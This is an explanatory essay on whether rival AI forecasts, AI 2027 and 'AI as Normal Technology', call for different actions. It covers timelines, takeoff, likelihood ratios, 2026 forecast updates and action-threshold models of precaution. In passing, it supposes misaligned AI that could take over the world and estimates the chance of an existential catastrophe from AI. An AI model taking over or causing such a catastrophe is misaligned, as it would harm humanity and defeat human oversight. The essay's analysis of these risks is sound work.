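# Whether rival AI forecasts differ in what they tell us to do

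## AI forecasts, observations and commitments to act

An AI forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, or have a stated effect on the world, and of what will follow. Governments, companies and individuals use these forecasts to decide which research to fund or which career to train for. Some forecasters expect AI to transform most of human life within about ten years, while others expect it to spread through the economy over several decades, much as electricity did. Yet people on opposite sides often expect nearly the same events over the next two or three years. Anyone who has to act within those years may wonder whether it matters, for now, which side is right.

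### Two forecasts from April 2025

The best-known pair of rival forecasts came out twelve days apart. The earlier one, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. It tells this as a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company. OpenBrain's AI agents are clumsy and unreliable in 2025, but the company uses them for its own research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, summarizes the rest in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to boost AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) arrives by early 2028. The story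 depends on one causal claim, that AI can increasingly do AI research, so each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The team calls this loop recursive self-improvement. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a mid-2025 reply to the rival camp, the team expects it to begin within two to ten years.

The rival camp consists of two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025) counts electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies, and it predicts that AI will have transformative effects, but over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor argue there, and in their newsletter of the same name, that many steps separate a gain in AI capability from any effect on society, and that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal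 Technology*, divide these steps into four stages, each with its own speed limit. The first is a method, such as a language model, and the second is a product, such as a code editor that runs on the model. The third is early adoption, when individuals build simple apps with the editor, and the fourth is adaptation, when people and organisations change how they work. The analogy is the electrification of factories, where the large gains came only after owners had rebuilt the factory around the new source of power. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks, which shows how long adaptation can take.

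The two causal claims conflict over recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow change because they think the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, in laws, habits and organisations, which a system cannot remove by improving its own design. Their prediction does not depend on capabilities reaching a limit. They cite self-driving cars, where better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better cars, but the loop took over two decades because safety limited how fast each round could grow. The AI Futures Project answers that a human teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the long loop reflects how much data present systems need, and future systems may need far less. They add that the adopters who matter most for their forecast are the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and use their own newest models at once.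 A superintelligence inside such a company could then help remove the barriers elsewhere.

Neither argument settles the matter. The historical evidence comes from cars and factories, which did not do research on themselves. That ability is the feature in dispute, and nobody has yet run a laboratory in which AI does all the research.

### Timelines and takeoff

The dispute conflates two questions, one about timelines and one about takeoff. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and forecasters differ on how long that period will last. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 and then thirty years of gradual improvement has a shorter timeline but a slower takeoff than someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence a year later.

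A forecaster can answer the takeoff question without committing to a timeline. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events in general. They asked participants to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate how likely it is that the rate of AI progress then more than triples. Someone who thinks the supposition far-fetched can still answer, and the answer reflects only their view of takeoff.

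A forecast date also means little until the forecaster has defined the event it refers to. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in Asterisk later in 2025, members of both camps agreed to use "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and so do virtually everything humans can do "in the cloud", faster and more cheaply. They still disagreed about what kind of thing strong AGI is. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they think no company could build it in the laboratory alone. It would have to develop through contact with the real world, at the pace the real world allows.

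Since nobody knows the date, a timeline is best given as a probability for each date. The most common summary is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Half of the probability lies after the median, sometimes very far after. The title *AI 2027* has misled people on this point. When the scenario came out, the median dates of Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively, and by the time of the joint essay they had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. All three thought the 2027 scenario was plausible but faster than their own median, so an uneventful 2027 would count only weakly against their forecasts. Forecasts also change as forecasters revise their models. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five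 years later than the group's earlier model had.

The spread matters even more for takeoff. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that a "superhuman coder" exists in March 2027. This is an AI that does the coding part of AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. They then estimate when three further milestones would follow.

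| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Speed of algorithmic progress compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | none | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000 times |

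They reach these dates in two steps. First they estimate how long human researchers, with a fixed stock of computers and no AI help, would need to get from one milestone to the next. Their central estimate for getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher is four years, with a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher and this stage takes no time. Then they estimate how much AI speeds up the work. A superhuman coder might write code about a hundred times faster, but they assume it makes research overall only five times faster, because someone still has to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. As the AI improves, that multiplier rises from five towards twenty-five, and in their simulation the four years shrink to about 0.3 years. The next two stages would take humans 19 and then 95 years, but by then the multipliers are so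 large that each stage takes only months in the median case.

If the multipliers are right, more than a century of human research fits into about thirteen months, but the multipliers are mostly informed guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and four outside forecasters they consulted put the first step at 0.55 years, nearly twice their own figure. A single date would also hide how uncertain the forecast is. The 80% interval in the last row of the table ends after 2100. Because an 80% interval leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, Kokotajlo and Lifland give at least one chance in ten to a takeoff of more than seventy years, even with a superhuman coder at work in 2027.

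Narayanan and Kapoor offer no such table. When the AI 2027 team asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025, and they decline to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045. They think such forecasting makes sense only within the AI 2027 team's worldview, and that human choices could still lead to very different futures. Their one long-range prediction in the joint essay is that for at least the next fifty years there will be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI. Beyond that, anyone comparing the two forecasts has to supply some of the probabilities for them. The comparison is also harder because Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Part of it is advice on how to treat AI, which someone could take without sharing the prediction.

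### The pragmatic maxim

Suppose two forecasters give the same probabilities to everything that anyone could observe before 2029. They are then *observationally equivalent until* 2029, meaning that no news story, test result or economic statistic from before that date could favour one over the other. This is plausible, since members of the two camps spent two days in July 2025 looking for strong near-term disagreements and found none. One might conclude that choosing between their forecasts makes no practical difference for now.

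This suspicion rests on the pragmatic maxim, a principle from American philosophy. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce describes a man on a horse-car who hesitates over whether to pay his fare with a nickel or five coppers. His hesitation is a small doubt, which ends when he decides what to do. Peirce holds that belief in general ends doubt by establishing a habit, a rule for how to act. Two beliefs that would produce the same actions in all circumstances are therefore the same belief in different words. To make an idea clear, we should consider which effects we think its object has that could conceivably bear on practice. Our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the object.

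Peirce's example is the dispute over the sacrament. Catholics hold that the bread and wine literally become flesh and blood, while most Protestants hold that they do so only figuratively. Peirce thinks it is foolish for the two sides to believe they disagree if they agree about every effect the bread and wine have on the senses, "here and hereafter".

Nearly thirty years later, William James brought the maxim to a wider public in *Pragmatism*, a course of lectures he gave in Boston and New York in the winter of 1906 to 1907. In *Lecture II*, "What Pragmatism Means", he recalls a camping party that had split evenly over whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and as the man walks round the tree to see it, it moves to keep the trunk between them. James replied that the answer depends on what one "practically" means by going round. If it means being north of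 the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Once the campers have drawn this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about, since they never disagreed about where the man or the squirrel would be.

Some disputes about AI are only verbal. People who define "AGI" differently can argue for hours over whether it will arrive by 2030 while expecting the same machines. But the two camps of 2025 disagree in substance by Peirce's maxim, because they expect very different 2040s and the maxim counts future differences as well as present ones. Peirce also says that a habit depends on what a person would do in any circumstances that might occur, however improbable. By this standard, two forecasters who behave alike this year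 already hold different beliefs if they would behave differently on learning that a company had fully automated its research.

That leaves the narrower question of whether the difference matters before 2029. "Practical consequences" can mean two things here, and James includes both when he paraphrases Peirce as saying that to be clear about an object, we need to know what sensations to expect from it and what reactions to prepare. In the first sense, two forecasts differ when they lead us to expect different observations. In the second, they differ when they have different *practical commitments*, meaning the actions, budgets, policies or plans that someone should adopt given the forecast, their values and the options open to them.

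Peirce saw no need to separate what we should observe from what we should do, because he thought that perception prompts every action and that every action aims at some perceptible result. That may be right over the whole of time. Within a given period, though, a difference in what we should do can appear before any difference in what we should observe, because people have to begin many actions long before the events that would justify them. Two neighbours may both expect a mild October, but the one who also expects a harsh January will already be ordering firewood. AI forecasts can likewise call for different actions during a period in which they predict the same observations.

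To find out whether two forecasts support different actions, a decision-maker can start by comparing their predictions date by date. If the predictions diverge next year, waiting until then may be enough to tell which forecast is right. If they match for longer, the next step is to work out which actions follow from each forecast, given the same values and options, and compare them. The decision can go ahead without resolving the disagreement if the actions are the same. If they conflict, it is worth looking for evidence that could distinguish the forecasts before the decision is due. That search may take years or fail, so the decision-maker also needs a plan for the meantime.

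## Checking whether two forecasts predict the same observations

Comparing the dates in two forecasts only works if both concern the same event, and often they do not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, and Sarma and colleagues note that this event also requires the economy to adopt the machines. People who quote these two dates may therefore not disagree. Even when the event is the same, rewording the question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

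A forecaster can have a shorter timeline than a colleague to one milestone and a longer timeline to the next. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for two milestones. An "Automated Coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the update expected the Automated Coder sooner than Eli Lifland did, but TED-AI later. Which of them expects faster progress therefore depends on the milestone.

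The first step is to choose one definition and ask both forecasters to use it. Some disagreement will remain. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

The next step is to replace each median with a full distribution. Two forecasters might share a median of 2035, while one gives the event a 5% chance of happening before 2029 and the other gives it 25%. For a decision due in 2029, those probabilities are the ones to compare. We also have to check what each forecaster assumes about policy, because predicting when the event would happen if nobody slowed AI development is different from predicting when it will happen. We can then list what each forecaster expects to see by certain dates, with a probability for each item, and mark the items where the probabilities differ.

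### The search for near-term disagreements

The two camps of 2025 tried something like the last step in July of that year, at a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants included Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team, Sayash Kapoor of the rival camp, and Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had been talking to both sides. They looked for questions about the near future on which the camps held strong and opposed views, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted the joint essay that appeared in Asterisk in November, and his co-authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Arvind Narayanan, revised it until they thought it represented their views.

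They agree in the essay that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, they expect people to move to the parts of a job that AI hasn't automated. They also expect that automating one step of AI research will leave another as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up, "but not dramatically so". They agree, too, on what would follow if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor helpfully concede in advance that their own view would then have failed, or would no longer be useful.

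Their dated predictions, set side by side, look like this.

| By | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 or 2028 | AI may outscore human experts on every benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 reports | The same |
| Early 2029 | Strong AGI has probably not arrived, and the world looks basically as it did in 2025 | The same, with strong AGI not expected any time soon |
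| End of 2029 | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website | The same |
| 2035 | Strong AGI has more likely than not arrived, and AI no longer makes such mistakes | Such mistakes probably persist for much longer |

The columns do not clearly differ until 2035. Both camps also agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, but that is only a minimum. Narayanan and Kapoor expect effects about as transformative as the internet's, whereas AI 2027 predicts that AI will very quickly go on to matter more than any earlier technology.

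However, the two camps agree less closely than the table suggests. In the essay, both camps "believe it is possible" that AI will reach the top of the benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither "would be that surprised" if AI could not book a flight in 2029. Two people can both call an event possible when one gives it a 20% chance and the other 80%. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland also say they agree "only barely" that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. The two camps expect the same most likely course of events up to 2029, but they give different probabilities to a much faster one. By the strict definition, their forecasts are therefore not observationally equivalent even over the period up to 2029, although neither side would bet heavily against the other on any single item in the first three rows.

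The two sides would also interpret some of their shared predictions differently if they came true. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that a high score does not show the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. An AI could fix the programming faults in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness, but a smaller one. It treats a few benchmarks, such as RE-Bench (a set of AI research tasks), as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. So if scores rise on schedule, each side can regard the result as consistent with its own view. To separate the forecasts, we would need an observation to which the two sides gave different probabilities beforehand.

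### What waiting can show

One way to test two forecasts against each other is to wait a few years and see whether AGI has arrived. The more their distributions over arrival dates overlap, the less we would learn from this, and published distributions overlap a great deal.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord compares his own distribution with Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's distribution, which was for TED-AI, peaked in 2028 but had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divides it by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later years. Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away, so he gives a 10% chance to the first three years. Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for short timelines,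 thought TED-AI more likely than not to arrive after the current term. Ord, whose median is later, still gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

Now suppose that someone finds both forecasts equally credible, and that three years pass without the event. Kokotajlo's forecast gave this outcome a probability of 72%, and Ord's gave it 90%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another:

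0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8

To update, we multiply the starting odds by this ratio. Even odds become 0.8 to 1, which means a 44% chance that Kokotajlo's forecast is the better one and a 56% chance that Ord's is. After three years of waiting, the observer has changed each probability by six percentage points.

If the event had occurred within the three years, the ratio would have been 0.28 / 0.10 = 2.8, and even odds would have moved to about 74 to 26 in Kokotajlo's favour. This is much stronger evidence, but it would come too late for most preparations. Someone who starts with even odds should also expect only a 19% chance of getting it, and an 81% chance of getting the weak evidence instead.

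Waiting longer helps distinguish the forecasts, but slowly. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 37% chance that the event will not have happened by January 2033. Ord does not give a figure for that date, but a straight line between his five-year figure and his median suggests about 71%. An observer who started with equal confidence in the two forecasts would therefore still give Kokotajlo's roughly a one in three chance of being right after seven years without the event.

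Even these figures probably overstate how well waiting would distinguish the two forecasts. Ord's forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. AI that matches experts might exist for some time before the rate of progress doubles. If Ord thinks so, he would give TED-AI more than a 10% chance of arriving within three years, and the ratio would be closer to 1.

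More data can also make forecasters less confident. When a reader asked whether another year of evidence would narrow the uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should. But if the evidence pointed to a later date, the uncertainty could grow, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

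Forecasters update on evidence that arrives before the event, and the AI 2027 team has done so often. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median year for AGI moved from about 2070 (in 2018) to 2027 (at the end of 2022), and Lifland's from 2060 (in 2021) to 2031 (in April 2025). The more recent medians, with AGI defined as TED-AI, are as follows.

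| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The last row is approximate because the update for that quarter gives no dates, only that both medians shifted earlier by about a year and a half. In August 2026, a reader of the charts in a further AI Futures Project update put Kokotajlo's median at November 2028. If that is right, his median moved more than two years later and then most of the way back within sixteen months. A comparison with a rival forecast may therefore go out of date sooner than the decision it was meant to inform.

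The largest change came that November, after METR had spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess was that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

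Five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 at 35 to 65%. The reader's figure for Kokotajlo in August was 23% by the end of 2027.

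This was the kind of early evidence the workshop had looked for, but it is not a clean test between the two camps. It surprised the AI 2027 authors as well, and the joint essay does not give Narayanan and Kapoor's probability for such a speed-up, so we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio. All six authors had predicted that research would speed up before strong AGI, but not dramatically. They never set a threshold for "dramatically", so we cannot say whether a doubling meets it.

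Most people also could not have made the observation themselves. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if we count Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump, with no other change in the rate of progress. So when we say that two forecasts are observationally equivalent until some date, we should say for whom. Staff at an AI company may be able to tell them apart months before a government department or a charity can.

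### Disagreements that are only verbal

Two forecasts can sound like opposites even when their probabilities are close, if they fall on either side of 50%. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* says that a superhuman AI researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027, while thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance under 50%, "but not so far under". If the actual figures were, say, 60% and 45%, hardly any plan would depend on the difference.

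In other cases, people stress different parts of the same distribution. Ord observes that those who worry about catastrophe say AI could transform the world within a few years, while more conservative commentators reply that ten to twenty years is more likely. Both claims are true on Ord's own distribution. The first group stresses the early years because so much would be at stake then, and the second stresses the later years because the transformation is more likely to happen then. The labels "short" and "long" don't reliably show whether forecasts differ either, because their meaning has changed. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner, who recalls that "short timelines" once meant ten to twenty years, which many people now call long.

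Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that AI's role in AI research would grow gradually, and that no single moment would mark the start of recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project replied that it agreed, since its model contains no sudden jumps, only curves that become very steep. Both sides can call the change gradual and still disagree about how much AI will improve in a given year, which is the figure needed to compare their forecasts.

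### Scenarios mistaken for medians

Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely to be true. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, although a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true. If a scenario contains ten independent claims, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten are correct is about 35%. A forecaster can therefore get a detail wrong and still be right about the main trend.

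In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at about 70 to 90% of the speed in its scenario, *AI 2027*. It judged the part set in mid-2026 to be less accurate, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario describes. This counts against the scenario, but only slightly against Kokotajlo's or Lifland's probability for TED-AI by 2030, which did not depend on the merger.

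Newspapers have confused scenario and forecast in a more basic way. In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, and that their median was later because the distribution has a long right tail. A few weeks later the team published its new model, and several newspapers compared the old mode with the date the model produced when every parameter was set to its median. The *Clarifying* post explains that this date can differ significantly from the median of the model's simulations. The newspapers also attributed the date to Kokotajlo, although the team's website had used the parameters of Lifland, who expects slower progress. They reported that an expert had put back the date of humanity's possible destruction, when Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2030. To avoid this mistake,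 we have to compare medians for the same milestone and the same person.

### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

AI forecasts can change what companies and governments do about AI, and therefore whether the forecasts come true. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If enough people believe the forecast and act on the advice, the predicted AI will not be built in 2027.

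The forecast is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Since August 2026, all the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts were less clear. The published notes implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, but the team admits that it had not thought much about the issue and that some members had assumed the opposite. So if a government had halted AI development in early 2026, it would have been hard to say whether the older forecasts had failed.

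The condition makes the forecast more precise but harder to test against a rival. Narayanan and Kapoor predict what will actually happen, and they expect laws and institutions to slow AI down. If an international agreement stopped the most advanced AI development in 2027 and little had changed by 2030, their prediction would look correct. The AI Futures Project's forecast would be neither confirmed nor refuted, because its condition would not have been met. We would then learn almost nothing from three uneventful years, already weak evidence in the example above, about how fast AI could have progressed.

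Such a slowdown is no longer a remote possibility. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, have not.

Forecasts can also change the future in ways nobody intended. Ord mentions American controls on advanced chip exports to China, which officials designed with short timelines in mind. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2035, China will have had thirteen years to build one, and the policy may have helped it get ahead.

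We can still compare a conditional forecast with an unconditional one if we ask each forecaster how likely a deliberate slowdown is and how likely the event is without one. Suppose someone gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody intervenes, thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown, and is sure that a slowdown would prevent TED-AI from arriving by then. The overall chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Another forecaster might also say 30% because she thinks a slowdown is very unlikely but the technical problems are harder. They would agree on the overall probability but disagree about how much a slowdown could achieve.

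## Working out what each forecast recommends

Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that AI will reach the top of today's benchmarks by the end of 2028. If it does, the first forecaster expects a rapid takeoff to follow with a 40% chance, and the second with a 2% chance. In January 2029, a government has to decide whether to take a costly precaution against a rapid takeoff, which it considers worthwhile if the chance of one exceeds 10%. It should take the precaution according to the first forecast but not the second, even though both forecasters predicted the same thing for every date up to the decision.

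Let O be the benchmark result, X the rapid takeoff, and P(X | O) the probability of X given O. The two forecasts are observationally equivalent until January 2029, but they can still differ on P(X | O) because X comes later. When O happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the government learns nothing about which forecaster to trust. A long record of correct benchmark predictions would not help either, since both forecasters would have the same record. If the government had to decide before the benchmark results came in, the chances of X would be 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% and 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8%, which are also on opposite sides of the 10% threshold. This calculation assumes that neither forecaster expects a rapid takeoff without O.

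Real forecasters also split in this way. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics. The groups disagreed very little about whether powerful AI would arrive, but very much about what would happen afterwards. The median chance they gave that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. Their median chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group. If such a catastrophe requires AI that powerful, dividing the second chance by the first gives the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI, which is roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned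 group. The division is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

### The action threshold

The 10% in the example has to come from somewhere. We can derive such a threshold by comparing what we expect to lose with the precaution and without it. Let

- p be the probability of the harmful event if we do nothing,
- L be the loss if it happens,
- C be the cost of the precaution, in the same units as L,
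- f be the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes.

Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, we pay C for certain and the risk falls to (1 − f) × p, so we expect to lose C + (1 − f) × p × L in total. The precaution is worth taking if the second amount is smaller than the first:

C + (1 − f) × p × L < p × L

Subtracting (1 − f) × p × L from both sides leaves C < p × f × L. We then divide by f × L to get the action threshold:

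p > C / (fL)

A precaution that costs 2 and halves the risk of losing 40 is worth taking if that risk is above 2 / (0.5 × 40) = 10%.

Doctors have reasoned like this for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a certain disease and can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, a lower one at which testing becomes worthwhile and a higher one at which the doctor should treat without testing. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues give the threshold for treating when no further test is available. It is the harm of the treatment divided by the product of the fraction of risk the treatment removes and the loss from the disease, which is C / (fL) in different letters.

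To apply the threshold to the two groups of 2023, suppose a precaution would remove enough of the risk to make fL equal to 100, in the same units as the cost.

| Cost of the precaution | Action threshold | Sceptics (0.12%) | Concerned group (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| 1 | 1% | Do not act | Act |
| 25 | 25% | Do not act | Do not act |

The groups should choose differently whenever the cost is between 0.12 and 20. Outside that range they should make the same choice, even though one group thinks the catastrophe is more than 160 times as likely as the other does.

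The sceptics' support would be weaker, however. At a cost of 0.1, the concerned group expects a benefit of 20, while the sceptics expect a benefit of 0.12, which only just covers the cost. If the precaution turned out to be 20% less effective, the threshold would rise to 0.125% and the sceptics should drop the precaution. A coalition that depends on a low-cost measure may therefore break up if the estimate of f changes slightly.

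People can also easily use the wrong p. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving, but using 90% as p and the loss from a catastrophe as L assumes that powerful AI always causes a catastrophe. If p is the chance that powerful AI arrives, L has to be the average loss over all the ways its arrival could turn out. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related mistake in medicine. When doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, they can count that event twice, once in the probability and once in the loss.

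### A 1% risk and a 25% risk

One sceptic in the 2023 study thought the size of the risk should make no difference to policy. They compared a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die with a 25% chance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptic reasoned that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

For a yes-or-no choice, the participant is right if the action threshold is below 1%, as it would be for many precautions against such a large loss. But the remark doesn't show that the two groups should agree, because the median sceptic's figure was 0.12%. A precaution with a threshold of 0.5% would be worth taking at 1% or 25%, but not at 0.12%. The study also defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than the death of 60% of humanity, as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

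Governments also have to decide how much to spend, and for that question the size of the risk matters a great deal. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. In simplified notation, the risk that remains after spending x is

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−αx))

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that even unlimited spending could remove, and α is how quickly risk falls as spending rises. Because of the exponential term, each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. It also reduces well-being by more, because people have less left to consume. Society should spend until the last dollar does only as much good as it would if people consumed it.

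Jones assumes in his central case that half the risk is removable, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He also assumes that the danger comes after ten years, and that an average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, about 180 times what the person consumes in a year. The table below gives the best annual spending under these assumptions. The last row comes from putting 25% into Jones's equation and is not his own figure.

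| Risk with no spending | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | none |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 25% | about 48% |

Raising the risk from 1% to 25% roughly triples the best budget, from a sixth of GDP to nearly half. The participant was therefore right that the response should not grow in proportion to the risk, but the increase is still very large. The model also has its own action threshold, a risk of about 0.24%, below which society should spend nothing. The sceptics' 0.12% is below that threshold, but we cannot apply the groups' figures directly, because Jones's risk falls within about a decade and theirs covers the period to 2100.

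The percentages are too uncertain to serve as a budget proposal. Jones has no data on how well spending reduces the risk, so he runs the model ten million times, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1%, but it is zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

### Why people with the same forecast may act differently

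The formula contains four quantities, and a forecast supplies only one. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may reach different conclusions, because their values, options, constraints and attitudes to risk may differ.

Values affect how we compare L with C. Djulbegovic and colleagues include them in the medical formula by multiplying the harm of the treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds it. Suppose a drug removes 80% of the risk of a second blood clot but causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take the drug if her risk of another clot is above 0.02 / 0.8 = 2.5%. If she thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot, her threshold is 5%. Two patients who face a 3% risk and agree on the medical facts may therefore be right to choose differently.

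For AI, the value judgment that matters most may be how much weight to give people who do not yet exist. Jones's central case gives them none. When he includes a future population as large as the present one, and counts each of those lives as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the forecast stays the same but the best level of spending on a 1% risk rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

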